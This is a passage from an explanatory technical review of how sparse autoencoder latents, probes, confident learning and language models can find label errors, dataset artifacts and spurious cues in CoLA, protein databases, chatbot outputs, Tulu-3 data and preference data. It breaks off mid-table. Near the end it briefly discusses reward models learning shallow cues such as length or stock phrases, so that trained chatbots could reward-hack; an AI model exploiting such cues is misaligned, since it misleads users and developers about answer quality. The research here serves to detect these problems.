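For somebody who wants to find wrong labels, the useful measures are precision and recall. Suppose the researcher flags every sentence on which the classifier contradicts CoLA. Precision is the share of flags that are disputed labels, and recall is the share of disputed labels that get a flag. Recall equals b, and

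precision = 0.25b / (0.25b + 0.75(1 − a))

If overall accuracy is 0.75, the two terms in the denominator are equal, so precision is one half for any value of b. The table shows this calculation for four invented classifiers.

| Classifier | a | b | Overall accuracy | Flags per 1,000 sentences | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies CoLA's labels | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
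| Flags few sentences | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Flags many sentences | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 125 | 25% |

If the accuracies in the CoLA test really were equal, the latent beat logistic regression by producing more flags, with about the same share of them correct. Those flags are still useful, because half of them being correct is twice what random flagging would achieve. But a researcher could also get more flags from logistic regression by lowering the probability at which it counts a sentence as ungrammatical. A fair comparison would count the wrong labels among the same number of top-ranked sentences from each method, which the researchers did not report.

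Small differences in overall accuracy can also change the precision of the flags. If the classifier with 100 flags had an overall accuracy of 0.77 and still found 50 disputed labels, it would have only 30 false flags, and its precision would be 62.5 per cent. Knowing that two classifiers have "about equal" accuracy is therefore not enough to tell which gives better flags.

Neither classifier would be safe for correcting labels automatically. Replacing CoLA's labels with the predictions of the classifier that flags many sentences would fix 150 of every 1,000 labels but introduce 150 new errors.

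Another possible explanation for logistic regression's poor score on disputed sentences is that CoLA's label is right and the judges are wrong on many of them, as with the one about Gilgamesh. A probe trained on CoLA could learn that linguists accept fronted verb phrases, and this test would then count its correct answers as errors.

### Random label noise

Subhash and Josh also flipped some labels on purpose, so that they knew which ones were wrong. They trained probes on 1,024 examples from each of more than 60 datasets, with a fixed share of the training labels flipped, and tested them on clean labels. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on more than 40 per cent of the datasets. At higher noise levels, it won on more than 60 per cent, and by wider margins.

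They attributed this to the probe's small number of latents. Their raw activation vectors had about 3,500 entries, more than the number of training examples. A regression with that many weights can fit nearly any set of labels, including wrong ones, unless it has a strong penalty on large weights. A probe with 100 latents is much less able to fit wrong labels.

In the full paper, the researchers repeated the test on all 113 datasets, at eleven noise levels from 0 to 50 per cent, and found no average gain from the SAE probe. They later added a note to the blog post saying their results had become "substantially more negative".

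It is unclear which change reversed the result. The paper used an SAE with about 16,000 latents instead of a million, 128 latents per probe instead of 100, and a different penalty on the probe's weights. It also reported average performance, while the blog post's headline figures were counts of wins. A method can win often and still not gain on average if its losses are larger. In the full paper, the SAE probe still scored higher on some datasets. Wins at the highest noise levels are also weak evidence, because labels contain no information once half of them are flipped at random, so whichever probe scores higher does so by luck.

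A short calculation suggests why latents might have no special advantage here. Suppose that the classes are balanced and a share q of the labels in each class flips at random. Let m₁ and m₀ be a latent's true average activations in the two classes. The examples now labelled 1 are a mixture of the two classes, as are those labelled 0, so the difference between their averages is

[(1 − q)m₁ + q m₀] − [(1 − q)m₀ + q m₁] = (1 − 2q)(m₁ − m₀)

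At q = 0.3, every latent's difference shrinks to 40 per cent of its true size. The ranking of latents stays the same apart from sampling error, so the right latents are still easy to find. The same formula holds for every entry of the raw activation vector, so random noise weakens the signal for both SAE probes and probes on raw activations. This noise acts much like a shortage of data, where SAE probes showed no meaningful gain either.

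Human errors are rarely as random as these flipped labels. If annotators always accept a certain construction, their labels shift a probe towards accepting it too, and more data won't correct this. A method that never learned from the labels should help most with such errors, but the flipping experiment doesn't test them.

The experiment also measured how well probes classify new examples rather than how well they find wrong labels in the training data. The researchers knew which labels they had flipped, so they could have computed the precision and recall of each probe's flags with little extra work.

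### Confident learning and loss trajectories

Researchers had standard methods for finding wrong labels long before they tried latents. The most prominent is confident learning. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes it step by step and compares it with other methods.

To run the method on CoLA, a researcher could use the same activations as Kantamneni and colleagues and split the sentences into five parts. The researcher trains a logistic regression on four parts, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every sentence has a predicted probability from a probe that did not train on it. Each label's threshold is the average predicted probability of that label among the sentences CoLA gives that label. A sentence is a suspect if its predicted probability for the label CoLA did not give it, "good" or "bad", exceeds that label's threshold.

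Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for "good" and 0.55 for "bad". A sentence marked good is a suspect if the probe gives it a 0.60 probability of being bad, since that is above 0.55. If the probe gives a sentence marked bad a 0.70 probability of being good, the prediction contradicts the label, but the sentence isn't a suspect because the probe usually gives good sentences a higher probability than that. The thresholds correct for a probe that tends to give higher probabilities for one label than the other. The method then estimates the number of errors in each class from the counts of suspects. One common version flags that many sentences, choosing those with the lowest probability for their recorded label.

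With only two labels, several of the scores in this field produce the same ranking. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) takes one of them from cleanlab, the main software for confident learning. That score is based on the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other. If the recorded label has probability p, this difference is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which gives the same order as p. Ranking by loss also gives this order. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same order when they applied logistic regression and sorted sentences marked good by their probability of being bad. They did not run confident learning, but their method was close to its ranking step, and the resulting list was at least as convincing as the latent's.

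A second group of methods watches how the loss on each example changes during training. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so a wrong label often has a high loss for longer than a correct one. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, average the loss over the E saved versions of a model:

score(x) = (1/E) Σₑ lossₑ(x)

They score only videos that the model did not train on, so it can't have memorised their labels. They planted wrong surgical-phase labels in recordings of gallbladder operations, and the score separated mislabelled frames from correctly labelled ones with an AUC of 0.92. They warn that a high score doesn't prove an error, since rare or ambiguous frames also have high losses. Somebody could do the same for CoLA by training a small language model on part of the data, saving a copy after each pass, and averaging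 each remaining sentence's loss across the copies.

Pickler and colleagues tested many such methods on images and tables. They let each method flag as many labels as were actually wrong, which makes precision and recall equal, and measured the share of errors it missed. The most reliable method averaged the predicted probabilities over all training passes and compared the recorded label's average with that of the most probable other label. On a set of small photographs where people had mislabelled 40 per cent of the images, it missed 12.6 per cent of the errors, while the best cross-validated version of confident learning missed 16.5 per cent. With 9 per cent of labels wrong, the figures rose to 23.4 and 29.5 per cent. A similar test would show whether the CoLA latent beats logistic regression, by counting the disputed labels among the 250 most suspicious of the 1,000 sentences in each ranking.

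Results on text are weaker than these. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that loss quickly gets worse at finding wrong labels once a model has memorised its training labels. On the same photographs with 40 per cent wrong labels, ranking by loss gave an AUC of 0.980 after two passes through the data and 0.757 after forty. In nine experiments with language models, the loss of the fully trained model averaged an AUC of only 0.564, barely better than guessing. A score summed over saved versions of the model averaged 0.760.

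Li and colleagues' own method needs only the final model. It computes how training on an example would change the model's weights, first with the recorded label and then with the closest alternative. The method flags the example if the pattern of changes looks more typical of its class under the alternative label. It averaged 0.723 on text.

They also give a useful identity for the share of examples that any method flags:

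share flagged = true error rate × recall / precision

For the hypothetical classifier that flags many CoLA sentences, the share flagged is 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.30, so using this share to estimate the error rate would give a figure five percentage points too high. The estimate is right only when precision and recall are equal.

Standard methods do worst when errors follow a pattern. Li and colleagues took a dataset with 100 kinds of object and changed some labels to a similar class, as a confused annotator might. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.691 when 40 per cent of labels were wrong in this way, compared with 0.967 when 60 per cent were wrong at random. A classifier can learn a consistent error as if it were part of the task, and then predict the wrong label even for examples it has never seen. In principle, a latent avoids this problem.

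No direct comparison seems to exist, so it is unknown whether this holds in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues compared latents only with probes. Pickler and colleagues left out methods that rely on a separate pretrained model, and Li and colleagues did not include latents among their scores. The experiment would be easy to run because confident learning works with any classifier. A researcher could add a consistent error to the labels, run confident learning once with raw activations and once with latents, and review the same number of flagged examples from each run.

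### Relabelling with a language model

A language model prompted to label the data has also never learned from the recorded labels, so it shares the latent's main theoretical advantage. The prompt can also define the task, whereas a researcher using an SAE has to hope that it contains a latent for the task.

In the CoLA case, the researchers scored everything else against the three judges' answers, so relabelling the data with those judges would have got a perfect score by construction. Anyone who trusts the judges that much could apply them to the whole dataset and skip the latent. The latent would save effort only if it reduced the number of sentences to judge, and logistic regression can do that too.

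But language models also make errors, and these often lean in one direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a language model's judgements of hate speech with human labels on 7,838 texts. The two differed on 13.6 per cent. The model found 91.8 per cent of the texts that people had labelled as hate, but only 81.7 per cent of the texts it marked as hate had that human label. Its most common mistake was to mark texts as hate when people had not. A researcher who treated each disagreement as a label error would have wrongly relabelled many texts as hate. The strict punctuation rule in the CoLA prompt probably had a similar effect.

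One safeguard is to use the model only to decide what people should check. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), human reviewers examined samples from two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found annotation errors in about 42 per cent of the items. Leading language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected answers, so much of the apparent model failure was due to bad data. The paper also proposes having a language model pick out the items most likely to be wrong and a person correct them. A latent could pick the items instead, but it would be worth the trouble only if it picked them better than the language model does.

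Fully automatic correction is harder. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class, trains a model that accounts for these mistakes, then gradually blends the model's predictions into the recorded labels. On image and text datasets, this reduced the share of wrong labels by about 25 per cent on average, which beat earlier correction methods but left most of the errors in place.

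### Missing annotations in protein databases

Label errors in scientific databases are different, because a missing annotation may only mean that nobody has looked, while an existing one usually has some evidence behind it. So when a latent is active on an entry without the annotation, the missing label is more doubtful than a linguist's deliberate marking of a sentence as grammatical.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found such cases using SAEs for ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences that processes amino acids much as a language model processes words. They looked for latents that were active where an annotation applied, using 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

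An annotation can cover hundreds of amino acids, while a latent that matches it may be active on only one or two. One latent was active on two positions in each of the 45 annotated regions of a certain enzyme family and nowhere else. Its recall was only 0.011 when counted by amino acid. Simon and Zou instead counted recall by region, which raised this latent's recall to 1.0, and still counted precision by amino acid.

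They then looked at the apparent false positives of latents that matched an annotation well. Latent 939 is active on a single amino acid within the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. In the remaining protein, the sequence around the active position closely resembled the others, and InterPro, another protein database, listed a Nudix motif for it. Latent 436 was also active on a protein with no annotation for a peptidase S1 domain, a region typical of certain protein-cutting enzymes, and the protein's InterPro entry confirmed that the domain was there.

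The protein examples are more convincing than the CoLA examples because the latents track their annotations much more closely. When a latent fits every protein but one, the exception is probably a missing annotation. At an AUC of 0.76, as with CoLA, exceptions are so common that each one is weak evidence. The confirmation for the proteins also came from a separate source, not from other language models.

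But since InterPro already had both annotations, a researcher could have found the two gaps without a model by comparing the databases. The latents would add more where no database has the answer. In one such case, Simon and Zou use latent 9046 to suggest where a group of bacterial enzymes binds a sugar compound and magnesium. They inferred the positions from a single protein with known binding sites, and say the suggestions still need to be validated.

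Simon and Zou present these as individual cases and give no error rate, so it is unclear how many of the latents' other false positives are real omissions. Their main baseline was individual neurons, only 46 of which clearly matched an annotation, compared with 2,548 latents, using the best layer for each. But a biologist who wants to complete the Nudix annotations could also train a probe on the existing ones and check its false positives in the same way. To test whether the latent finds more than the probe, one could hide a random tenth of the known annotations and count how many each method recovers with the same number of flags.

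## Finding artifacts in large text collections and preference data

Latents can also help researchers study unlabelled texts. They can help show how two collections differ, such as the answers of two chatbots, or which properties occur together in one collection more often than expected. Some of these patterns will be artifacts of how the texts were produced or gathered. Probes need labels to predict, so the main alternative to an SAE is a language model that reads the texts and lists patterns in them.

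### Comparing collections

The toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an SAE with 65,536 latents. The reader need not be the model that wrote the texts. For each latent, the toolkit takes the highest activation at any token of a text and counts the latent as present if that activation is above zero. The latent's frequency pᵢ in a collection is the share of texts in which it is present, and its score in a comparison of collections A and B is

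Dᵢ = pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)

With more than two collections, the toolkit subtracts the highest frequency among the others from the frequency in the target collection.

Frequency ignores the size of an activation, so ranking by it doesn't favor latents with large activations the way ranking by mean difference does. Text length is a bigger problem. A latent that activates by accident on one token in 1,000 will be present in about 18 per cent of texts with 200 tokens and 63 per cent of texts with 1,000 tokens, so it would rank high in any comparison of short texts with long ones.

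A language model then writes a new description for each of the 200 latents with the largest differences, based on ten texts that activate the latent and ten that do not. It condenses these descriptions into at most ten hypotheses. A language model judge checks every text for each hypothesised property. This serves the same purpose as tabulating the final characters of human and machine texts, but it requires a model to read the texts, whereas the table needed only a few lines of code.

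The team first tested the method on differences they already knew. One test compared film descriptions from a single genre with descriptions from outside it, and another compared ordinary chatbot responses with versions in a particular tone, such as "casual". GPT-5 gave a result 1 point if it matched the known difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The SAE's top five latents averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. As a baseline, the team gave both collections to GPT-5 and asked for one sentence on the main difference. This baseline scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. The scoring prompt instructed GPT-5 to use the closest match in a list, which may have given the SAE five attempts and the baseline only one.

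Some of the SAE's lower scores are harsh, though. The top latent for the tone "organized" got only half a point. It was active at the transition from question to answer in educational material. The paper gives two accounts of how the team made this dataset, and in one of them, the instruction for that tone was to write each response as a list of questions and answers. If that account is right, the latent detected exactly what the texts had in common.

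### Differences nobody had named

The team then looked for unknown differences between chatbots. They gave 1,000 chat prompts to Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models, and searched for behaviours that set one model apart from the rest. For comparison, a language model read the responses to each prompt side by side and listed differences, which the team either clustered or summarised into at most ten hypotheses. The table shows some of the results as the model's lead over the next-highest model, in percentage points, according to the judge. The three methods worded their hypotheses differently, so small gaps between columns mean little.

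| Habit | Model | SAE | Language model, clustered | Language model, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers further help | Grok-4 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 17.7 |
| Uses tables | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 34.6 | 7.7 |
| Contains corrupted characters | GPT-OSS-120B | 35.4 | not listed | not listed |
| Adds a short "TL;DR" summary | GPT-OSS-120B | not listed | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| Opens with "Of course!" or similar | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9 | 13.1 | not listed |

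The corrupted characters are the best example of an artifact. Either the model wrote them or something damaged its text before it was added to the dataset. A reader looking for differences in style or reasoning could easily overlook them. However, the SAE missed the summaries, which both baselines found.

On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than the baselines'. They also passed the judge's check more often when one model was compared with many. When only two sets of responses were compared, they passed about as often as the baselines' hypotheses and together covered about as many responses or slightly fewer. The researchers suggest that language models struggle to combine thousands of loosely worded observations into one specific claim. An SAE latent is the same in every text, so its occurrences can be added up across texts.

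Comparing many models also took fewer tokens with the SAE (3.5 million) than with the baselines (25.3 or 27.5 million), because the toolkit processes each response once and can reuse the result in every comparison. With two models, the reduction was only about twofold. Token counts are an imperfect measure of compute, since a 70-billion-parameter reader model processed most of the SAE's tokens, and the totals exclude the compute used to train the SAE.

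*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) challenges the need for an SAE here. In its baseline, a language model lists the differences between two models' responses, and software groups similar differences. A language model then turns each group into one hypothesis and assigns it to whichever of the two compared models showed it more often. The baseline was competitive with the SAE method on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, chosen without any particular difference in mind. This fits the table above, where clustering came close to the SAE on two of the three habits that both found. The SAE's advantage is therefore clearest when comparing many collections, and much of that advantage is lower cost.

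### Properties that occur together

An artifact can also sit inside a single collection. If all the French texts in a dataset happen to contain emojis, a model trained on it may learn to add emojis whenever it writes French. To find such pairs, the toolkit measures how much more often two latents are present in the same text than chance would predict, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

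NPMI(i, j) = ln[ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / (−ln P(i, j))

P(i) is the share of texts with latent i, and P(i, j) is the share with both latents. The NPMI is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose that, among 1,000 texts, one latent is present in 20, another in 40, and both in 10. If they were independent, we would expect both in fewer than one text. Their NPMI is about 0.55.

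An SAE of this size has over 2 billion pairs of latents, and most of the strong correlations are obvious, like "dog" with "pet". The toolkit therefore keeps only pairs with a high NPMI in which the two latents' descriptions differ in meaning. It can also drop pairs that are active on the same or neighbouring tokens, since the two latents often represent the same concept. A person then has to read the remaining pairs and the texts in which they occur.

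To test this, the researchers planted ten artificial texts at a time among 990 texts from the Pile. One set was in Croatian with many emojis, another discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and a third gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered the planted pairs of traits. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

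The team repeated the test with 10,000 texts, split into ten batches for the language model. When the baseball texts made up 1 per cent of the collection, the language model detected the correlation in all ten batches, but at 0.2 per cent it detected it in none. At the lower rate, each batch contained only about two of the planted texts, while the SAE could count all twenty.

The test is easier than real use would be, because the researchers used keywords such as "croatian" and "emoji" to pick the relevant pairs from the SAE's list. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to notice them among all the others. The method also depends on the dictionary. An SAE with about 16,000 latents on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B recovered none of the planted correlations, probably because it often had no suitable latent. For example, none of its latent descriptions mentioned Croatian or Slavic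 languages.

On a set of real internet comments, the toolkit found that latents for offensive language co-occur with latents for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, it linked questions and answers with software, and biographies with category labels. The researchers read the texts and found that the first pair came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the second from Wikipedia. Both are major sources of the Pile, so the method had correctly detected traces of how the collection was assembled. But the language-model baseline also linked programming with a question-and-answer format, and the judge confirmed that pair with an NPMI of 0.84.

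In a wider check, a judge relabelled a sample of texts for many of the pairs. By these labels, the SAE's pairs generally had a higher NPMI than pairs from the language model or from a topic model based on word counts. Part of that lead comes from selection, since the toolkit only proposes pairs with a high NPMI by its own count. The topic model is also a weak representative of word-count methods, because it groups words that occur together, so a strong correlation can disappear inside a single topic. A stronger baseline would be the NPMI of individual words and symbols, which could well find that emojis go with common Croatian words, though an academic tone would be harder to detect.

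### The phrase in Tulu-3's training data

The most convincing case concerns Tulu-3, an open chatbot made by training Llama 3.1 8B on example prompts and responses. The toolkit's developers searched 10,000 of these examples for latents in the prompts that correlated with latents in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt correlated with a latent for "hope" in the response, which seemed odd. They read the examples and found that many responses to mathematics prompts contained the words "I hope it is correct".

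They then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase and what triggered it. By comparing examples with and without the phrase, they identified five properties of a prompt that might matter, then wrote new prompts that varied them. Tulu-3 used the phrase especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, such as a story about someone buying apples. Such prompts sometimes triggered it even in programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chatbot built on the same underlying model, never used it.

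The researchers traced the phrase to a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that wrote the training examples. It is unclear whether the developers meant Tulu-3 to learn the phrase. The finding is well confirmed in both the raw training data and the trained model's behaviour.

The language-model baseline produced up to ten hypotheses from each batch of 1,000 examples and did not find the phrase "I hope it is correct". Many of its hypotheses were true but useless, such as that translation requests occur with translated text. Counting repeated phrases would have been a better baseline here because the wording hardly varies, but it would have listed the phrase among many harmless stock phrases. Linking the phrase to multi-part problems and characters would still have required a further comparison.

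### Dense embeddings

Researchers usually group and search texts with dense embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning but whose individual entries nobody can interpret. The toolkit has the advantage of letting researchers choose which latents to use. In one test, the team grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Dense embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. When the team used only the latents related to step-by-step reasoning, the toolkit grouped the solutions by how they were written, with one group using words like "First" and "Then".

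These groups were less distinct. A language model given only the group descriptions assigned 55 to 75 per cent of the solutions to the correct group, compared with 42 to 98 per cent for the groups from dense embeddings. The toolkit therefore helps mainly when a researcher wants to sort by something other than subject, as is often the case when looking for artifacts.

Search gave a similar result. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding returned texts about loops, while the SAE returned texts that repeated themselves. The researchers measured search by mean average precision, which is 1 if every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one. On chatbot responses, the SAE scored 0.418 and the strongest embedding baseline scored 0.373. On users' prompts, the baseline scored higher, 0.412 to 0.361. Combining the two methods beat either one alone on five of the six datasets,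 so they seem to find different things.

### Cues that reward models learn

Each example in preference data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a rater chose. Developers often use these data to train a reward model to predict raters' choices, then use that model to train a chatbot. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot may learn to give needlessly long answers.

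Early work looked for such cues inside the reward model. In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters and ablated latents to see which ones changed its scores. Latents active on web addresses lowered the score, as did a latent for the phrase "I don't know". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised the score. The researchers confirmed these effects by editing answers and rescoring them, although ablating the latents rarely removed the whole effect.

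A simple count then traced two of the cues to the training data. Of the pairs in which only one response contained "https://", raters had rejected that response in 940 and preferred it in 199. A reward model that always penalised a web address would be right in about 83 per cent of these pairs. The pattern was much weaker for "I don't know", with 230 rejected and 165 preferred. The count needed no SAE, but the latents suggested what to count. The experiment had no baseline, so it is unknown whether someone who only read the highest-scoring answers would have noticed the same cues.

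Some latents that raise a reward model's score are legitimate. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes latents that go with human preferences, including one for structured calculation and programming and another for ethical topics such as privacy. These look like qualities that developers want, though a model could reward the appearance of careful analysis without the substance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests a way to tell the difference. It notes that a reward model can reverse its preference when someone only rephrases a response, and it uses an SAE to look for latents that predict the raters' choices but change under such edits. Paraphrasing should change a latent for a stock phrase but not one for sound reasoning.

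### Cues that raters reward

A reward model can also have quirks of its own, so a researcher who wants to know what the raters preferred should study the data directly. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven preference datasets. It builds on an earlier method for generating hypotheses. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), that method uses a regression to pick the latents that best predict an outcome and a language model to describe them.

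For preference data, Movva and colleagues subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a small SAE with 32 latents on the differences. About four latents are active on a typical pair. The sign of a latent's activation shows which response has more of the property it represents. A language model describes each latent based on five pairs, and another checks the description on 300 more. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions pass this check, and they drop the rest.

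They then estimate each latent's effect on the raters' choices with a logistic regression:

Pr(rater chooses A) = σ(α + βⱼ zⱼ + γ ℓ)

Here zⱼ is the latent's activation, ℓ is the difference in length between the two responses, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The model includes ℓ because longer responses tend to have more of everything, so a latent for bullet points could otherwise seem to affect preferences when the effect is due to length. The table shows some of the results as the change in a response's chance of winning when it has the property.

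| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

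The HH-RLHF result agrees with the 2024 experiment, in which a reward model trained on the same dataset learned to penalise "I don't know". The agreement is good evidence that the cue is real because the two SAEs used quite different inputs: a reward model's activations and embeddings of the responses.

The team also read the pairs behind the largest effects. On LMArena, a public website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, pairs with a high activation on the refusal latent usually had one response that rightly refused a toxic request and another that often complied. Users overwhelmingly voted for the second. In Community Alignment, the prompts had little to do with the environment, so raters were probably objecting to an irrelevant digression about sustainability. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even in answers where they are relevant.

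Some raters had explained their choices in comments that the SAE was never given, and the team used these comments as a separate check. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the four active latents, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive latents. The high rate for random latents shows that an explanation can match a latent loosely, but the gap between the two rates is large.

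As in the 113-dataset study, supervised classifiers predicted the labels better than the latents did. Across five datasets, a regression on the latents had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with about 0.70 for a regression on the full embeddings and 0.766 for a reward model. The gap between the latents and the reward model varied a lot by dataset. On LMArena the latents reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the short list of properties accounts for most of what is predictable there. On HH-RLHF the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so the list misses much of what raters cared about.

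The language-model baseline was Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain individual choices, then groups and ranks them. Movva and colleagues took the top ten properties from each method on five datasets. Of the SAE's 50 properties, 43 significantly predicted the raters' choices, compared with 28 of the baseline's. When both sets were included in one regression, 34 of the SAE's properties and 21 of the baseline's were significant. The baseline missed the preferences for unsafe answers and for heavy formatting on LMArena, and its principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly. But it did better on a dataset about safety, where 8 of its properties remained significant in the joint regression, compared with 4 of the SAE's. Movva and colleagues also mention that another method based on prompting a language model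 had already found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety.

The SAE seems to matter in this procedure. When the team replaced it with the 32 embedding entries that varied most, about 13 descriptions passed the check, and with 32 principal components only about 5 did. But both baselines are unsupervised, so they don't show what someone could learn by reading the pairs that a supervised probe scores most confidently.

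Movva and colleagues used the refusal latent to repair the LMArena data. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs on which it was most active and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other scores hardly changed. Users probably did prefer the answers they chose, so their votes were wrong only for someone who wants a safe chatbot. Once that person knows refusals are the problem, a language model can find them without an SAE. The team used a language model to identify explicit refusals in 8.8 per cent of the dataset, but did not test whether reversing labels chosen that way would work as well.

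## Removing a cue from a classifier by ablating latents

Finding a cue doesn't stop a classifier from using it. If the cue is misleading in some examples, a researcher can collect more of them or weight them more heavily in training. But if every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, the data has no such examples. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, for this case.

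### How SHIFT works

SHIFT needs a classifier built on a language model, the labelled data it was trained on, and SAEs for various parts of the model. The researcher first estimates how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and lists the latents with the largest effects. A person then looks at the texts that activate each listed latent and the words it makes more likely to come next, and judges whether the latent is relevant to the task. The researcher ablates the irrelevant latents, and can then retrain the classifier on the same data while keeping them at zero.

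The difference in average activation helps researchers inspect a dataset, but the first step does not use it because a latent can be far more active on nurses than on professors and still have no effect on the classifier. This happens when the classifier does not use the latent's direction.

Ablating a set S of latents changes the activation vector x to

x′ = x − Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ(x) vᵢ

The rest of the vector is unchanged, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so any trace of the cue in that part remains. The model computes its later layers from x′, so ablating an early latent can also weaken later latents that depend on it.

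### Estimating each latent's effect

Marks and colleagues measure a latent's importance by its indirect effect. This is the change in some measure m of the classifier's output when the latent's activation a goes to zero. For a text t,

IE(m; a; t) = m(t | do(a = 0)) − m(t)

The expression do(a = 0) means the researcher sets a to zero and lets the model compute everything after it as usual. In SHIFT, m can be the classifier's loss, −log C(y | t), where C(y | t) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y. A positive effect means the loss rises without the latent, so the latent was helping the classifier get the training example right.

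An exact calculation takes a separate run of the model for every latent. The team trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, one for the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer and three for each of the six layers. Together these have more than 600,000 latents. Most are inactive on any one text, but the rest are still too many to test one at a time, so the team estimated the effects from slopes:

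IE(m; a; t) ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

The derivative ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust a model's weights, gives this rate for all the latents at once. Multiplying the rate by −a estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly with the activation.

The loss often doesn't change in a straight line as a latent's activation falls to zero. Suppose a classifier gives a nurse's biography a score of 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88 for "nurse" and a loss of 0.13. A latent for female pronouns has an activation of 3, and each unit adds 1 to the score. Ablating the latent lowers the score to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31, so the true effect is 1.19. But the slope of the loss at the current activation is only −0.12, because the classifier is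 already confident and a slightly lower score barely changes the loss. Multiplying this slope by the change in activation, −3, gives a straight-line estimate of 0.36, less than a third of the true effect.

A better estimate averages the slope at several points between zero and the actual activation:

IE(m; a; t) ≈ −a · (1/N) Σ_α (∂m/∂a at activation αa)

With N = 10 and α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, the estimate in the example is 1.28, close to the true value. Marks and colleagues used the ten-point version because they found that the single slope, though usually accurate, underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model. They summed each latent's effects over the tokens in each biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and put the latents above a threshold on the list for reading. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024), a post about the ideas behind SHIFT, Marks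 calls the threshold arbitrary.

### The biographies test

The test data came from *Bias in Bios* (2019). De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations by searching web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They took the occupation from the first sentence and then removed that sentence, so a classifier has to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They inferred gender from pronouns. In their invented example of a nurse, the remaining text mentions weight loss surgery and patient support, but it also contains the gender cues "She" and "Nancy".

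Marks and colleagues made two sets of nurse and professor biographies from this collection. The ambiguous set had only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They ran the ambiguous set through Pythia-70M, averaged each biography's activation vectors at the second-to-last layer, and trained a logistic regression on the averages to predict profession. They did not change the language model.

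On the balanced set, this classifier got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time. With "nurse" counted as "woman" and "professor" as "man", the same predictions got gender right 87.4 per cent of the time, so the classifier had mostly learned gender.

The team inspected 67 latents and judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of these were active on gendered pronouns or names. One was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely to come next, so they ablated it. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse".

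The 2024 preprint tested only Pythia-70M. The published version adds Gemma-2-2B, for which the team judged 43 of the 46 listed latents irrelevant. The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy should be near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
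|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
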